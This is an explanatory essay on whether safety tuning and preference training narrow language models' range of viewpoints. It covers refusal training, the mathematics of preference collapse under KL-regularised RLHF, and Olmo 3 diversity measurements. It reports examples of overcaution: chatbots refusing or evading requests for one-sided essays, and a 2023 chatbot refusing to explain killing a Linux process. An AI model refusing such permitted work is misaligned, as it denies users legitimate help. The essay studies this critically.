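# Does safety tuning narrow language models' capacity to articulate radical or dissenting positions?

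## What is being asked, and how models are trained

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that generate text. Companies build them in two broad steps. They first train a model to predict an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. This writing includes communist pamphlets, royalist tracts and a good deal of unfashionable philosophy. They then train the model to behave as an assistant, which means answering questions, following instructions and refusing requests that the company considers harmful. People disagree about whether the second step leaves models less willing or less able to express radical or dissenting views, partly because they use the same complaint to describe several different faults.

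A student might ask a chatbot to write the best case for abolishing private property. The chatbot may refuse, which is the easiest fault to spot. An evasive answer is similar, in that the student gets a balanced overview of the debate instead of the one-sided case they asked for. Or the chatbot may accept but write a poor version of the argument, one that no socialist would recognise, with a rebuttal in every paragraph. This last fault is a failure of steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts a viewpoint when explicitly told to.

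Another fault shows up only if the student never asks for the view. If the student asks a hundred times how a country should deal with unaffordable housing, every answer may recommend looser building rules and some subsidy, and none may mention common ownership of land. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses the term "default collapse" for this concentration of answers on one perspective when prompts name no viewpoint.

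A model can have any of these faults without the others. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat or dairy until it learns that the user is vegan, then switches to vegan ones. Its default is narrow, but it is easy to steer. Similarly, a model could give a hundred market-friendly answers about housing and still write an excellent essay for abolishing private property when asked. A different model might mention common ownership quite often when the topic is housing, yet refuse to write the essay because the word "abolish" resembles something in its safety training. A third might raise the view readily and accept the request, but write the kind of half-hearted case an opponent would.

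A poor essay proves little by itself, though, because small models argue badly for everything. To claim a *loss* of steerability, a researcher has to compare the essay with what the same model wrote before the training in question, or at least with its essay in defence of private property. The reason the essay is poor also matters. Dierking and colleagues separate "can't" failures from "won't" failures by showing the model two answers and asking which one fits the requested view. If the model picks correctly but still does not answer from that view, it has kept some grasp of the position, and the failure is a "won't".

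### The training stages

The first stage is text prediction, or pretraining. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, for a given stretch of text, the token that actually came next (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers published the data and intermediate versions, and reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and responds with a question about the capital of Germany. Given the student's request, a base model might produce four more essay titles, as if it were completing an exam paper. Its failure to write the essay is therefore weak evidence of what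 it has learned, and researchers who compare base models with chatbots need some way to get an answer from the base model. The two are also no longer so clearly separated, since the Olmo developers deliberately put some instruction data into the later part of base training.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict text, but the text is now requests followed by good answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly ten thousand such examples, mostly from human writers. Olmo 3 used more than two million, and other companies' models wrote many of the answers. A model trained on those answers can pick up the habits of the models that wrote them, including any caution they learned in their own training.

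Preference training comes next. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model judges which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Unlike SFT, both methods also show the model what to avoid. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Hedging is also a matter of style, so if graders tend to prefer essays with a cautionary last paragraph, such paragraphs will become more common, even if nobody has written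 a rule about private property.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, mostly mathematics and programming. Software can't check a political essay this way, but about a fifth of the prompts at this stage for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, are general conversation. Another language model scores the quality of many of the replies.

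In practice, training is messier than this sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that teams working on reasoning and software agents often skip preference training. Lambert reports that leading models go through many rounds of training, and that some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one model.

### Where the safety part sits

Safety tuning is the part of post-training that aims to prevent harmful output. Developers teach refusals mainly during SFT and preference training. In SFT, they pair a harmful request with a polite refusal as the model answer. In preference training, they mark the refusal as better than a compliant answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one such recipe, in which the developers also add harmless requests. Without these, the safety data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals,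 and the model could learn to refuse short requests. Lambert recalls a similar error in public chatbots from 2023 that would not explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer.

Safety data makes up a small share of post-training data, at least for models whose data is public. In Ettinger and colleagues' tables, it accounts for about 4% of SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think and 5% for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly. In preference training, the shares are about 6% and 10%. The reinforcement learning stage has no safety category.

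That does not fully settle which effects belong to safety tuning, because other training steps can have similar effects. When the developers ran the reinforcement learning stage of the larger Think model for about three times as many steps, its score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, even though the data for that stage had no safety category (the conversation prompts may have included a few relevant ones). The developers also removed SFT examples whose reasoning excessively reflected "Chinese political values". This step directly affects which political views a model learns to express, but it was part of general data cleaning and was not classed as safety work.

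Outsiders can rarely isolate the effects of safety tuning. Most developers who publish a model's weights publish only the finished version. Alibaba, for example, did not release a base model for Qwen 3 32B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that teams inside companies keep revising preference data, safety policies and reward models, so no single point separates a model before safety tuning from the same model after it. Chatbots also run behind separate filters that intercept prompts and responses, so a user who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

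Most studies therefore measure post-training as a whole, either by comparing a base model with its finished version or by questioning the finished version alone. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that earlier work often blamed a particular training method without separating it from the data used. A narrower range of views might come from refusal training, graders' preferences, copying other models' answers, or the effort to make answers relevant and correct. Lambert similarly blames refusals less on RLHF than on the guidelines a company's team gives for its data. That seems right, if incomplete, so evidence about post-training bears on safety tuning only by inference unless a study varies the safety data on its own.

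### Radical and dissenting positions

A dissenting position rejects the prevailing opinion, or the authorities, in a given place and time. A radical position calls for replacing basic institutions or moral assumptions, whether or not it favours violence. A pacifist who wants to dissolve the state is as radical as an insurrectionist, but only the insurrectionist gives a safety team an obvious reason to worry, because safety policies typically target violence.

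The student's request supplies an example from the left. An example from the right is the proposal to replace an elected parliament with a hereditary monarch who governs. An example from philosophy is antinatalism, the thesis that bringing a person into existence always harms that person, so having children is wrong. A filter for content about suicide could catch antinatalism, even though it threatens no government. An example of criticism of a government is the claim that the Chinese officials who ordered troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 committed a crime and should have stood trial.

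That last claim is a dissenting view in Beijing but a common one in Paris. It is hardly radical in either city, since it is a demand for a trial rather than for a new political order. The labels also change over time. Rule by monarchs was the norm in eighteenth-century Europe, and people who wanted to abolish it were radicals. In the Soviet Union of the 1930s, the state had abolished private ownership of land and factories, so a citizen who argued for restoring it was both a radical and a dissenter. Anyone testing whether models can voice such positions therefore has to specify whose prevailing opinion they are using as the baseline. Questions on which large parties in one country disagree, such as gun control or tax rates in the United States, do not test for radical positions, however heated the disagreement.

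### What counts as a range of views

Output diversity is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ in wording or meaning. Viewpoint diversity is how many distinct positions appear and how often each one does. Answers can easily vary in wording while taking the same position. For *PERSPECTRA*, a collection of arguments on controversial topics, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write out each of 762 opinions in five different ways. A program that compares wording would find 3,810 different texts, but they contain at most 762 opinions. Measures of meaning help only partly, because two essays can both support a land tax with entirely different evidence.

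Variety within one answer is also distinct from variety across many. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the two their usual names. A model shows Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable positions, which it may do within a single answer. It shows distributional pluralism if, over repeated answers, it gives each position about as often as some stated population does.

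Suppose a hundred people each ask a chatbot who should own a country's land, and there are five serious positions: private owners, private owners who pay a heavy land tax, the state, local co-operatives, and nobody. One chatbot gives everyone the same text, which describes all five positions. Each reader sees five views, but the answers don't vary at all. A second chatbot argues for a single position in each answer. Fifty readers get private ownership, twenty-five the land tax, fifteen the state, eight co-operatives, and two nobody. If those shares match opinion in the country, this is distributional pluralism, although each reader sees only one view. A third chatbot argues for the land tax every time, but words each answer differently. A measure of variation in wording would score it as far more diverse than the first chatbot, although it presents only one of the five positions.

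Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the two ideals may conflict. The example shows why, since an answer that includes every view cannot also be a single view sampled from a range. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that longer conversational answers typically include a few perspectives, so Overton pluralism fits current training more easily. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sorted five answers to each of 434 contested questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". They found that a tuned model behaved like the first chatbot, answering "both" more often and varying less between answers. Whether this counts as narrowing depends on which kind of pluralism is the goal.

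Neither Overton nor distributional pluralism guarantees a radical position much space. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence favours it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", and developers may impose further limits for safety. An unpopular proposal to abolish private property could fail that test, so a model could fully satisfy Overton pluralism without ever mentioning it. Under distributional pluralism, the proposal would appear as often as people hold it, perhaps in two of every hundred answers. Sorensen and colleagues also define a third kind, steerable pluralism, which is another name for steerability, the model's ability to take up a given perspective when asked. That perspective need not be popular, though they would still let developers rule some out, such as hate speech.

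## Theory: how preference training can make a majority view nearly the only one

Suppose that 60 of every 100 raters prefer answers that defend private ownership of land, and 40 prefer answers that defend common ownership. Under the standard mathematics of preference training, a model trained on their judgements can easily defend private ownership 98% of the time rather than 60%, even if every rater was careful and the developers did not want to suppress anything.

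### The objective and its solution

RLHF and DPO aim at the same target. In the notation that Dierking and colleagues use, training looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_base(y|x) is the same probability for the model before preference training, which has usually been through SFT despite the label "base". The reward r(x,y) is the score that the reward model gives the answer, and E is the average over the trained model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, and is the average of ln(π/π_base) over the trained model's answers.

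The number β is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Many papers use the same letter for the strength, so a value of 0.1 in those papers is 10 here.

The model that maximises this expression is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, ideal training multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(βr) and then rescales.

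To see why, take two answers A and B and move a little probability from B to A. The average reward rises in proportion to r_A − r_B, and the penalty rises in proportion to (1/β) × [ln(π_A/π_base,A) − ln(π_B/π_base,B)]. At the optimum these two changes are equal, because otherwise moving more probability in one direction or the other would help. Rearranging shows that the odds of A against B equal the base model's odds times e^(β(r_A − r_B)).

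The rewards are learned from raters' votes, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who prefer A to B equals e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). A 60:40 split therefore means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the base model gives each view half the time, then with β = 10 the odds of A over B become e^(4.05), about 58 to 1, and A appears in 98% of answers. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and A appears in 60% of answers, matching the raters' split.

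*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use penalty strengths between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts β between 10 and 100 rather than at 1. By its Proposition 3.1, if a share p of raters prefers an answer, the answer's probability after ideal training is proportional to π_base × p^β. In the paper's example, an 80:20 split at β = 10 leaves the minority answer with a probability of about one in a million.

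They extend the result to more than two answers, so it can be applied to the five positions on land described earlier. Suppose raters' first choices split as in that example, from 50% for private ownership and 25% for the land tax down to 2% for ownership by nobody, and the base model gives all five equally often. At β = 10, the trained model gives private ownership in 99.9% of its answers and the land tax in nearly all the rest. It proposes that nobody should own land about once in 95 trillion answers.

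### When the dissenting view starts rare

A radical view is probably uncommon in the base model's answers too, so an even starting point likely overstates its initial share. The table gives the share of answers that express view B for different starting points, calculated from the formula.

| Base model, A:B | Raters, A:B | B at β = 1 | B at β = 10 | B at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 60:40 | 40% | 1.7% | almost 0% |
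| 50:50 | 51:49 | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 98:2 | 60:40 | 1.3% | 0.04% | almost 0% |
| 98:2 | 50:50 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 98:2 | 40:60 | 3% | 54% | almost 100% |

When B starts at 2% and raters lean against it, β = 10 leaves it in roughly one answer in 2,800. Even β = 1 no longer reproduces the raters' 60:40 split, because the result also depends on B's low starting probability in the base model. If raters are indifferent, B stays at 2% whatever β is. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove the general case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Ideal training never changes the relative frequency of answers with equal rewards, so weakening the penalty doesn't make a rare one more common.

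The last row is the exception, because a rare view that raters slightly prefer can overtake the common one. The two views are equally likely when β is about 9.6. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the penalty as a knob that sets whether the model favors high-reward answers that the base model rarely gives or lower-reward answers that it often gives.

### Is the collapse built in?

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. Xiao and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, although earlier work had often blamed poor reward models. The trained model matches the raters only if β = 1 and the base model gives every answer equally often, which no real language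 model does.

Xiao and colleagues also checked how uneven the starting probabilities are in real models. For each prompt, they drew two answers from a small model (Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B) and compared their probabilities. One answer was very often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains a good part of this imbalance, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes longer texts much less probable. Two essays for the same position can differ enormously in probability because of length alone. The imbalance therefore overstates the problem for dissent, which depends on the total probability of all the texts that express a position.

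Dierking and colleagues extend the argument from texts to views. If every answer that expresses one view receives at least Δ more reward than every answer that expresses the other, ideal training multiplies the odds of the first view over the second by at least e^(βΔ). This condition is strong, and the guarantee no longer applies if a brilliant essay for common ownership outscores a dull one for private ownership, as may well happen.

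Whether the result counts as a collapse depends partly on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that any answer with some probability in the base model keeps some probability after training. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires all high-reward answers to have a high probability. They show that the objective often has a one-sided solution by construction, and so fails this standard even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimisation. The stricter standard seems the right one for this subject, because a view that appears once in 95 trillion answers is absent in practice.

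Slocum and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and treats the penalty as only a counterweight. The formula partly supports both accounts. Average reward is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring answer, so without a penalty, an answer preferred 51:49 would get all of it. A stronger penalty limits this effect, but it does so by keeping the model closer to the base model, which has its own majority views. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests treating the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. On that reading, setting β = 10 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times.

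For factual questions, this may be good. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they use, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. If the 40% who preferred B simply misread the answers, the model should ignore them. The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish a careless minority from a principled one, because both produce the same 60:40 split. Xiao and colleagues therefore want to match raters' shares only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

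### The direction of the penalty

An older diagnosis attributed the loss of variety to how the KL penalty measures distance. KL is asymmetric, and the standard "reverse" form averages over the trained model's answers, so it mainly penalises producing text that is improbable under the base model. The penalty for dropping a view can be very small. If a view fills 2% of the base model's answers, removing it entirely adds −ln(0.98), or about 0.02, before the weight 1/β. "Forward" KL averages over the base model's answers instead, and becomes infinite if the trained model drops any of them completely. In 2023 Wang, Jiang and colleagues generalised DPO to other divergences, including forward KL, hoping to preserve more variety.

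In later theory, the choice of divergence penalty matters less. Xiao and colleagues show that the base model's bias remains under every divergence that Wang and colleagues considered. GX-Chen and colleagues find that forward and reverse penalties lead to different solutions, but that either solution can be varied or concentrated. Whether it is varied or concentrated depends mostly on the strength of the penalty and the size of reward gaps relative to base probabilities. Even an infinite penalty for removing a view completely does not prevent that view from becoming very rare.

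GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The ideal solution would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers, so real training can apparently narrow answers further than that solution requires. But when they trained another small model on ordinary chat prompts, the average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to between 3.88 and 3.96, a change within the margin of error.

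### Raters' liking for typical text

The analysis so far assumes that raters have no bias beyond their opinions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people also prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, whatever its merits. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as true quality plus a weight α times the log of the answer's base probability. Inserting this reward into the solution raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + αβ. A weight of only 0.1 at β = 10 would square them, so a 98:2 split in the base model between answers of equal quality would become about 2,400 to 1.

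*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated weight on typicality of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure it. These estimates use the average log probability per token, so one cannot put them directly into the exponent. They are good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of its size. It is plausible that raters also mark down political arguments for being unfamiliar, but this is an inference, because the pairs were not chosen for political content.

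Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user asks for several answers, say five, with their probabilities, instead of one answer. In creative writing this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. This suggests that much of the variety is still in the model after tuning, but ordinary prompts don't bring it out, and users have to know to ask for several answers. Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the valid answers within 100 attempts after the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

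### Remedies that change the training

Xiao and colleagues calculated that the trained model would reproduce the raters' shares exactly if training dropped the comparison with the base model and instead rewarded entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. In practice this produced gibberish, because the comparison with the base model also keeps the text readable. Without it, OPT-1.3B's perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is, where lower is usually better) was 2,344, against about 7 with the standard method.

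Their repaired version rewards entropy only for answers that the base model considers reasonably likely. It cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and the average answer more than doubled in length. The measured entropy of the outputs fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards entropy. Matching raters more closely on pairs of answers evidently doesn't guarantee more variety overall.

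Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which keeps the base model but splits the KL penalty into two terms with separate weights. The entropy term favours variety, and the cross-entropy term favours text that is probable under the base model. Standard training gives both terms the same weight, 1/β. With weight a on entropy and b on cross-entropy, the solution becomes proportional to π_base^(b/a) × p^(1/a).

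In the table's hard case, B starts at 2% and 40% of raters prefer it. Standard training at β = 10 leaves B at 0.04%. With b still at 0.1 but a raised to 0.2, B gets about 1.8%. With a = 1 it gets 31%, most of the way to the raters' 40%. However, the smaller exponent on the base model's probabilities also makes nonsense more likely. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high settings, and they recommend intermediate ones.

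In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied text, but it soon makes the text incoherent. In mathematics, a mild setting of Soft Preference Learning solved more hard school problems than DPO when given 128 attempts (58% against 49%), but fewer easy problems when given one attempt (24% against 34%).

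They also tried the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 60 political statements, and generated 32 open-ended answers to each. Stances varied more than under DPO and about as much as with a high sampling temperature, but with more coherent text. Still, one printed answer credits the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon with a muddled sentence about class and gives a page number for it. The measure was only the spread of agreement on a four-point scale, so we can't tell from it whether any answer took a radical position.

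*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO formula but changes the pairs of answers that go into it. The method samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then contrasts the most unusual of the high-scoring answers with the most common-looking of the low-scoring ones, whereas ordinary DPO would contrast the best answer with the worst. An answer can count as unusual because it is improbable under the model, because its words are rare, or because another language model judges it to be different.

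The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, named more than 10% of its invented characters Astrid. The new method made names, birthplaces and occupations up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO did, and raised diversity by 74.6% on a task that asked for five keywords for a story. Quality stayed similar, though Lanchantin and colleagues had to add training pairs to keep it from falling for the invented characters. The method requires many sampled answers per prompt, 100 in the story task.

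None of those tasks involved opinions. The selection rule would favour a rare essay for common ownership only if the reward model already scored it near the top, so it would not help a view that graders dislike. Soft Preference Learning leaves more room for unpopular views, but only in proportion to raters' support, so a position that one rater in a thousand likes would still be very rare. Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, avoids this by letting the developer set each stance's target share directly.

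### What the formula leaves out

The theory predicts that a model's answers will concentrate on one view. Which view depends on the raters and the base model, both of which are inputs to the theory. If raters favoured abolishing private property by 60 to 40, training on their preferences with a weak enough penalty could produce a model that rarely defended private property.

Xiao and colleagues also assume that the model can represent any distribution of answers and that training finds the best one. Real training stops early, which leaves the model closer to its starting point, an SFT model whose answers may already be narrow or too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in tendency towards collapse and that, depending on the model and the data, answers can end up less or more varied than the target. The 98% in the opening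 example is therefore what perfect optimisation would produce, and a given model may stop well short of it.

The formula also treats each prompt separately. Asking for the best case for common ownership of land is a different prompt from asking who should own land. For the first prompt, raters compare a good essay for common ownership with a bad one, so their own views on land need not matter much. In theory, a model's default answer can collapse to the majority view while the model remains perfectly steerable. In a real model, the same parameters produce the answers to both prompts, so training on one can alter the answer to the other, and only experiments can establish how much.

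Trained refusals fit the formula poorly for the same reason. If 99% of graders followed a guideline and preferred a refusal, ideal training at β = 10 would make that refusal almost certain, but its reward would reflect a company's written policy rather than the spread of opinion among raters. Developers also teach refusals during SFT, which this objective does not describe. And because the formula handles one prompt at a time, it cannot explain how a refusal learned from dangerous requests spreads to harmless ones that resemble them.

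## Comparisons of base and tuned models: how varied the output is

The most direct way to check whether post-training narrows a model is to give the base model and the tuned model the same prompt many times and compare how much their answers vary. Researchers have done this mostly with summaries, stories and mathematics problems, and much less with political questions. They largely agree that tuned models give more similar answers, but disagree about how much of the lost variety was worth having and whether post-training created the sameness or only brought out a tendency the base model already had.

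### How to measure variety

Wording is the easiest thing to compare. A program counts the distinct words and short phrases across all the answers, and corrects for length because longer texts contain more of them.

Researchers compare the meaning of texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. A common measure of semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

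The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, it takes the K-by-K table of pairwise similarities, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ (numbers that describe how much of the variation lies in each independent direction). The score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Sixteen identical answers have one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals 1, so they score 1. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers have two eigenvalues of 1/2 and score 2. Sixteen unrelated answers score 16.

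Essays on the same question are never unrelated, though. Suppose eight answers repeat one essay defending private ownership of land, and eight repeat another defending common ownership. If an embedding model rates the two essays as 0.7 similar because they share a topic and vocabulary, the score is only about 1.5, even though the answers split evenly between opposite positions.

Rare views also have little effect on the score. If the five positions on land from earlier were held in shares of 50, 25, 15, 8 and 2%, and their texts really were unrelated, they would score 3.5. If the rarest position disappeared, the score would still be 3.3.

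A last measure of variety is disagreement, scored by a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the version Karouzos and colleagues use, a score of 0 means the answers all imply one another, 1 means they are neutral on balance, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh agreements. This comes closest to measuring opinion, since "land should belong to everyone" and "land should belong to its owners" have nearly the same wording but make different claims. However, the classifier was trained on single sentences, so the measure compares answers by position, the first sentence with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Two essays that reach opposite conclusions at different points may not register as contradicting each other.

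### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. In 2025, Murthy, Ullman and Hu found less conceptual diversity in tuned models, for example in the colours they associate with words. The same year, West and Potts found that base models did better than tuned ones at tasks that call for randomness or creativity.

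Karouzos and colleagues (April 2026) looked for the stage at which the variety goes missing. They used 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model:

- Think learned during SFT from about 2.3 million examples, whose answers came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
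- Instruct started from Think's SFT version and trained on about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero skipped SFT and preference training, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. PRISM is a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, many of them about values and controversial topics.

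| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety occurred during SFT. Instruct regained some variety when it trained on the broader data, then lost much of it again during DPO. Both lines used the same methods in the same order, so the method alone can't explain at which stage the loss occurs. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but not how far it falls in the end. They acknowledge that Instruct's partial recovery may also come from retraining a model that had already narrowed.

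On creative writing prompts, Think's wording became more varied after post-training, with its score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories became more alike in meaning, with semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only distinct words would have made the model appear more diverse after post-training.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning can leave variety intact, but not whether it would still do so in a model that people would want to use as an assistant. The earlier argument about why the training objective concentrates probability applies to answers that differ in reward. Most RL-Zero versions were rewarded only for mathematics, code or following instructions about format, so the rewards had little bearing on how the model discusses values. Training also had little effect on the quality of its answers about values. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's PRISM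 answers to the base model's between 52% and 63% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 94% for Think. On school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero versions got 50–61% right at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also turned off Think's written reasoning to test whether reasoning before answering made the answers converge. On PRISM, this raised semantic diversity from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. They conclude that nothing done at the time of use can fix the problem alone, which seems too strong given that they tested one intervention. Asking for several answers at once, as described earlier, restored much of the variety in creative writing.

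### What happened on contested questions

The Think line's 78% fall in diversity on PRISM is the study's most directly relevant result on dissent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to narrow training data, arguing that two models cannot represent the range of perspectives such questions need. But Instruct, which also learned from a broader set of sources, retained the same 22% of its diversity. Think also lost 80% of its diversity when summarising news articles, so contested subject matter doesn't seem to explain the size of the fall.

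On PRISM, the contradiction score was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Think's answers had become very similar by the embedding measure, with the Vendi score falling from 4.6 to 1.6, yet they still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. The answers may support different sides in much the same language, or they may be incoherent, with small claims that happen to conflict. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

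They read Instruct's score, which is below 1, as a sign that its stances have converged as well as its phrasing. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. A change from 1.09 to 0.95 is small on a scale from 0 to 2, and on WildBench, their other set of prompts for studying values, Instruct scored almost the same as the base model (1.05 and 1.06).

Karouzos and colleagues are clear that no step in this experiment identifies what position an answer takes. A model could keep a high diversity score while losing whole viewpoints, or get a low score while keeping the stances that matter most. To find out whether tuning removed viewpoints, a person or a model would have to read the answers and record whether each one favours private ownership, common ownership or something else.

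Because the base model only continues text, some of its variety on PRISM probably comes from drifting off topic. Its wording score there was only 0.24, against 0.74 for Think, which suggests that it repeated itself a lot. Such text could score well for semantic diversity without containing many views on the question.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

If a base model gives ten different answers to a sum and nine are wrong, a tuned model that always gives the right one is less varied but better. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the drop in diversity came from losing wrong answers by measuring diversity across all 16 answers and again across only the correct ones. Any drop among the correct answers is a real loss of alternatives.

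Real narrowing accounted for an estimated 83% of the fall in variety on instructions with checkable constraints, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems, and less than 10% on another. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and these amounted to 1.7 effectively different solutions. Think got about 15 right, but these amounted to only 1.3.

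This was possible for only six tasks, all of which have answers that software can check. PRISM is not one of them, because software cannot check an answer to a question such as who should own land. The method therefore cannot show how much of the 78% is rubbish and how much is lost opinions.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about quality by counting diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. They find that preference-tuned models, particularly those trained with reinforcement learning, often have lower diversity than SFT or base models on ordinary measures but produce more diversity among good outputs. For example, if a base model writes 100 programs and only five work, at most five different programs count, however varied the other 95 are. A tuned model with 90 working programs could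 have ten different ones, even if most are near-copies.

This is a strong objection to treating a base model's raw variety as a stock of ideas that post-training destroys, since a garbled paragraph about property isn't a dissenting view. The result is harder to apply to political argument, because Shypula and colleagues chose tasks that need no human judgement, but judging the quality of an essay for abolishing private property requires it. If the people or models that set the threshold tend to mark down unfamiliar arguments, the threshold will remove dissent, and this will be counted as quality control.

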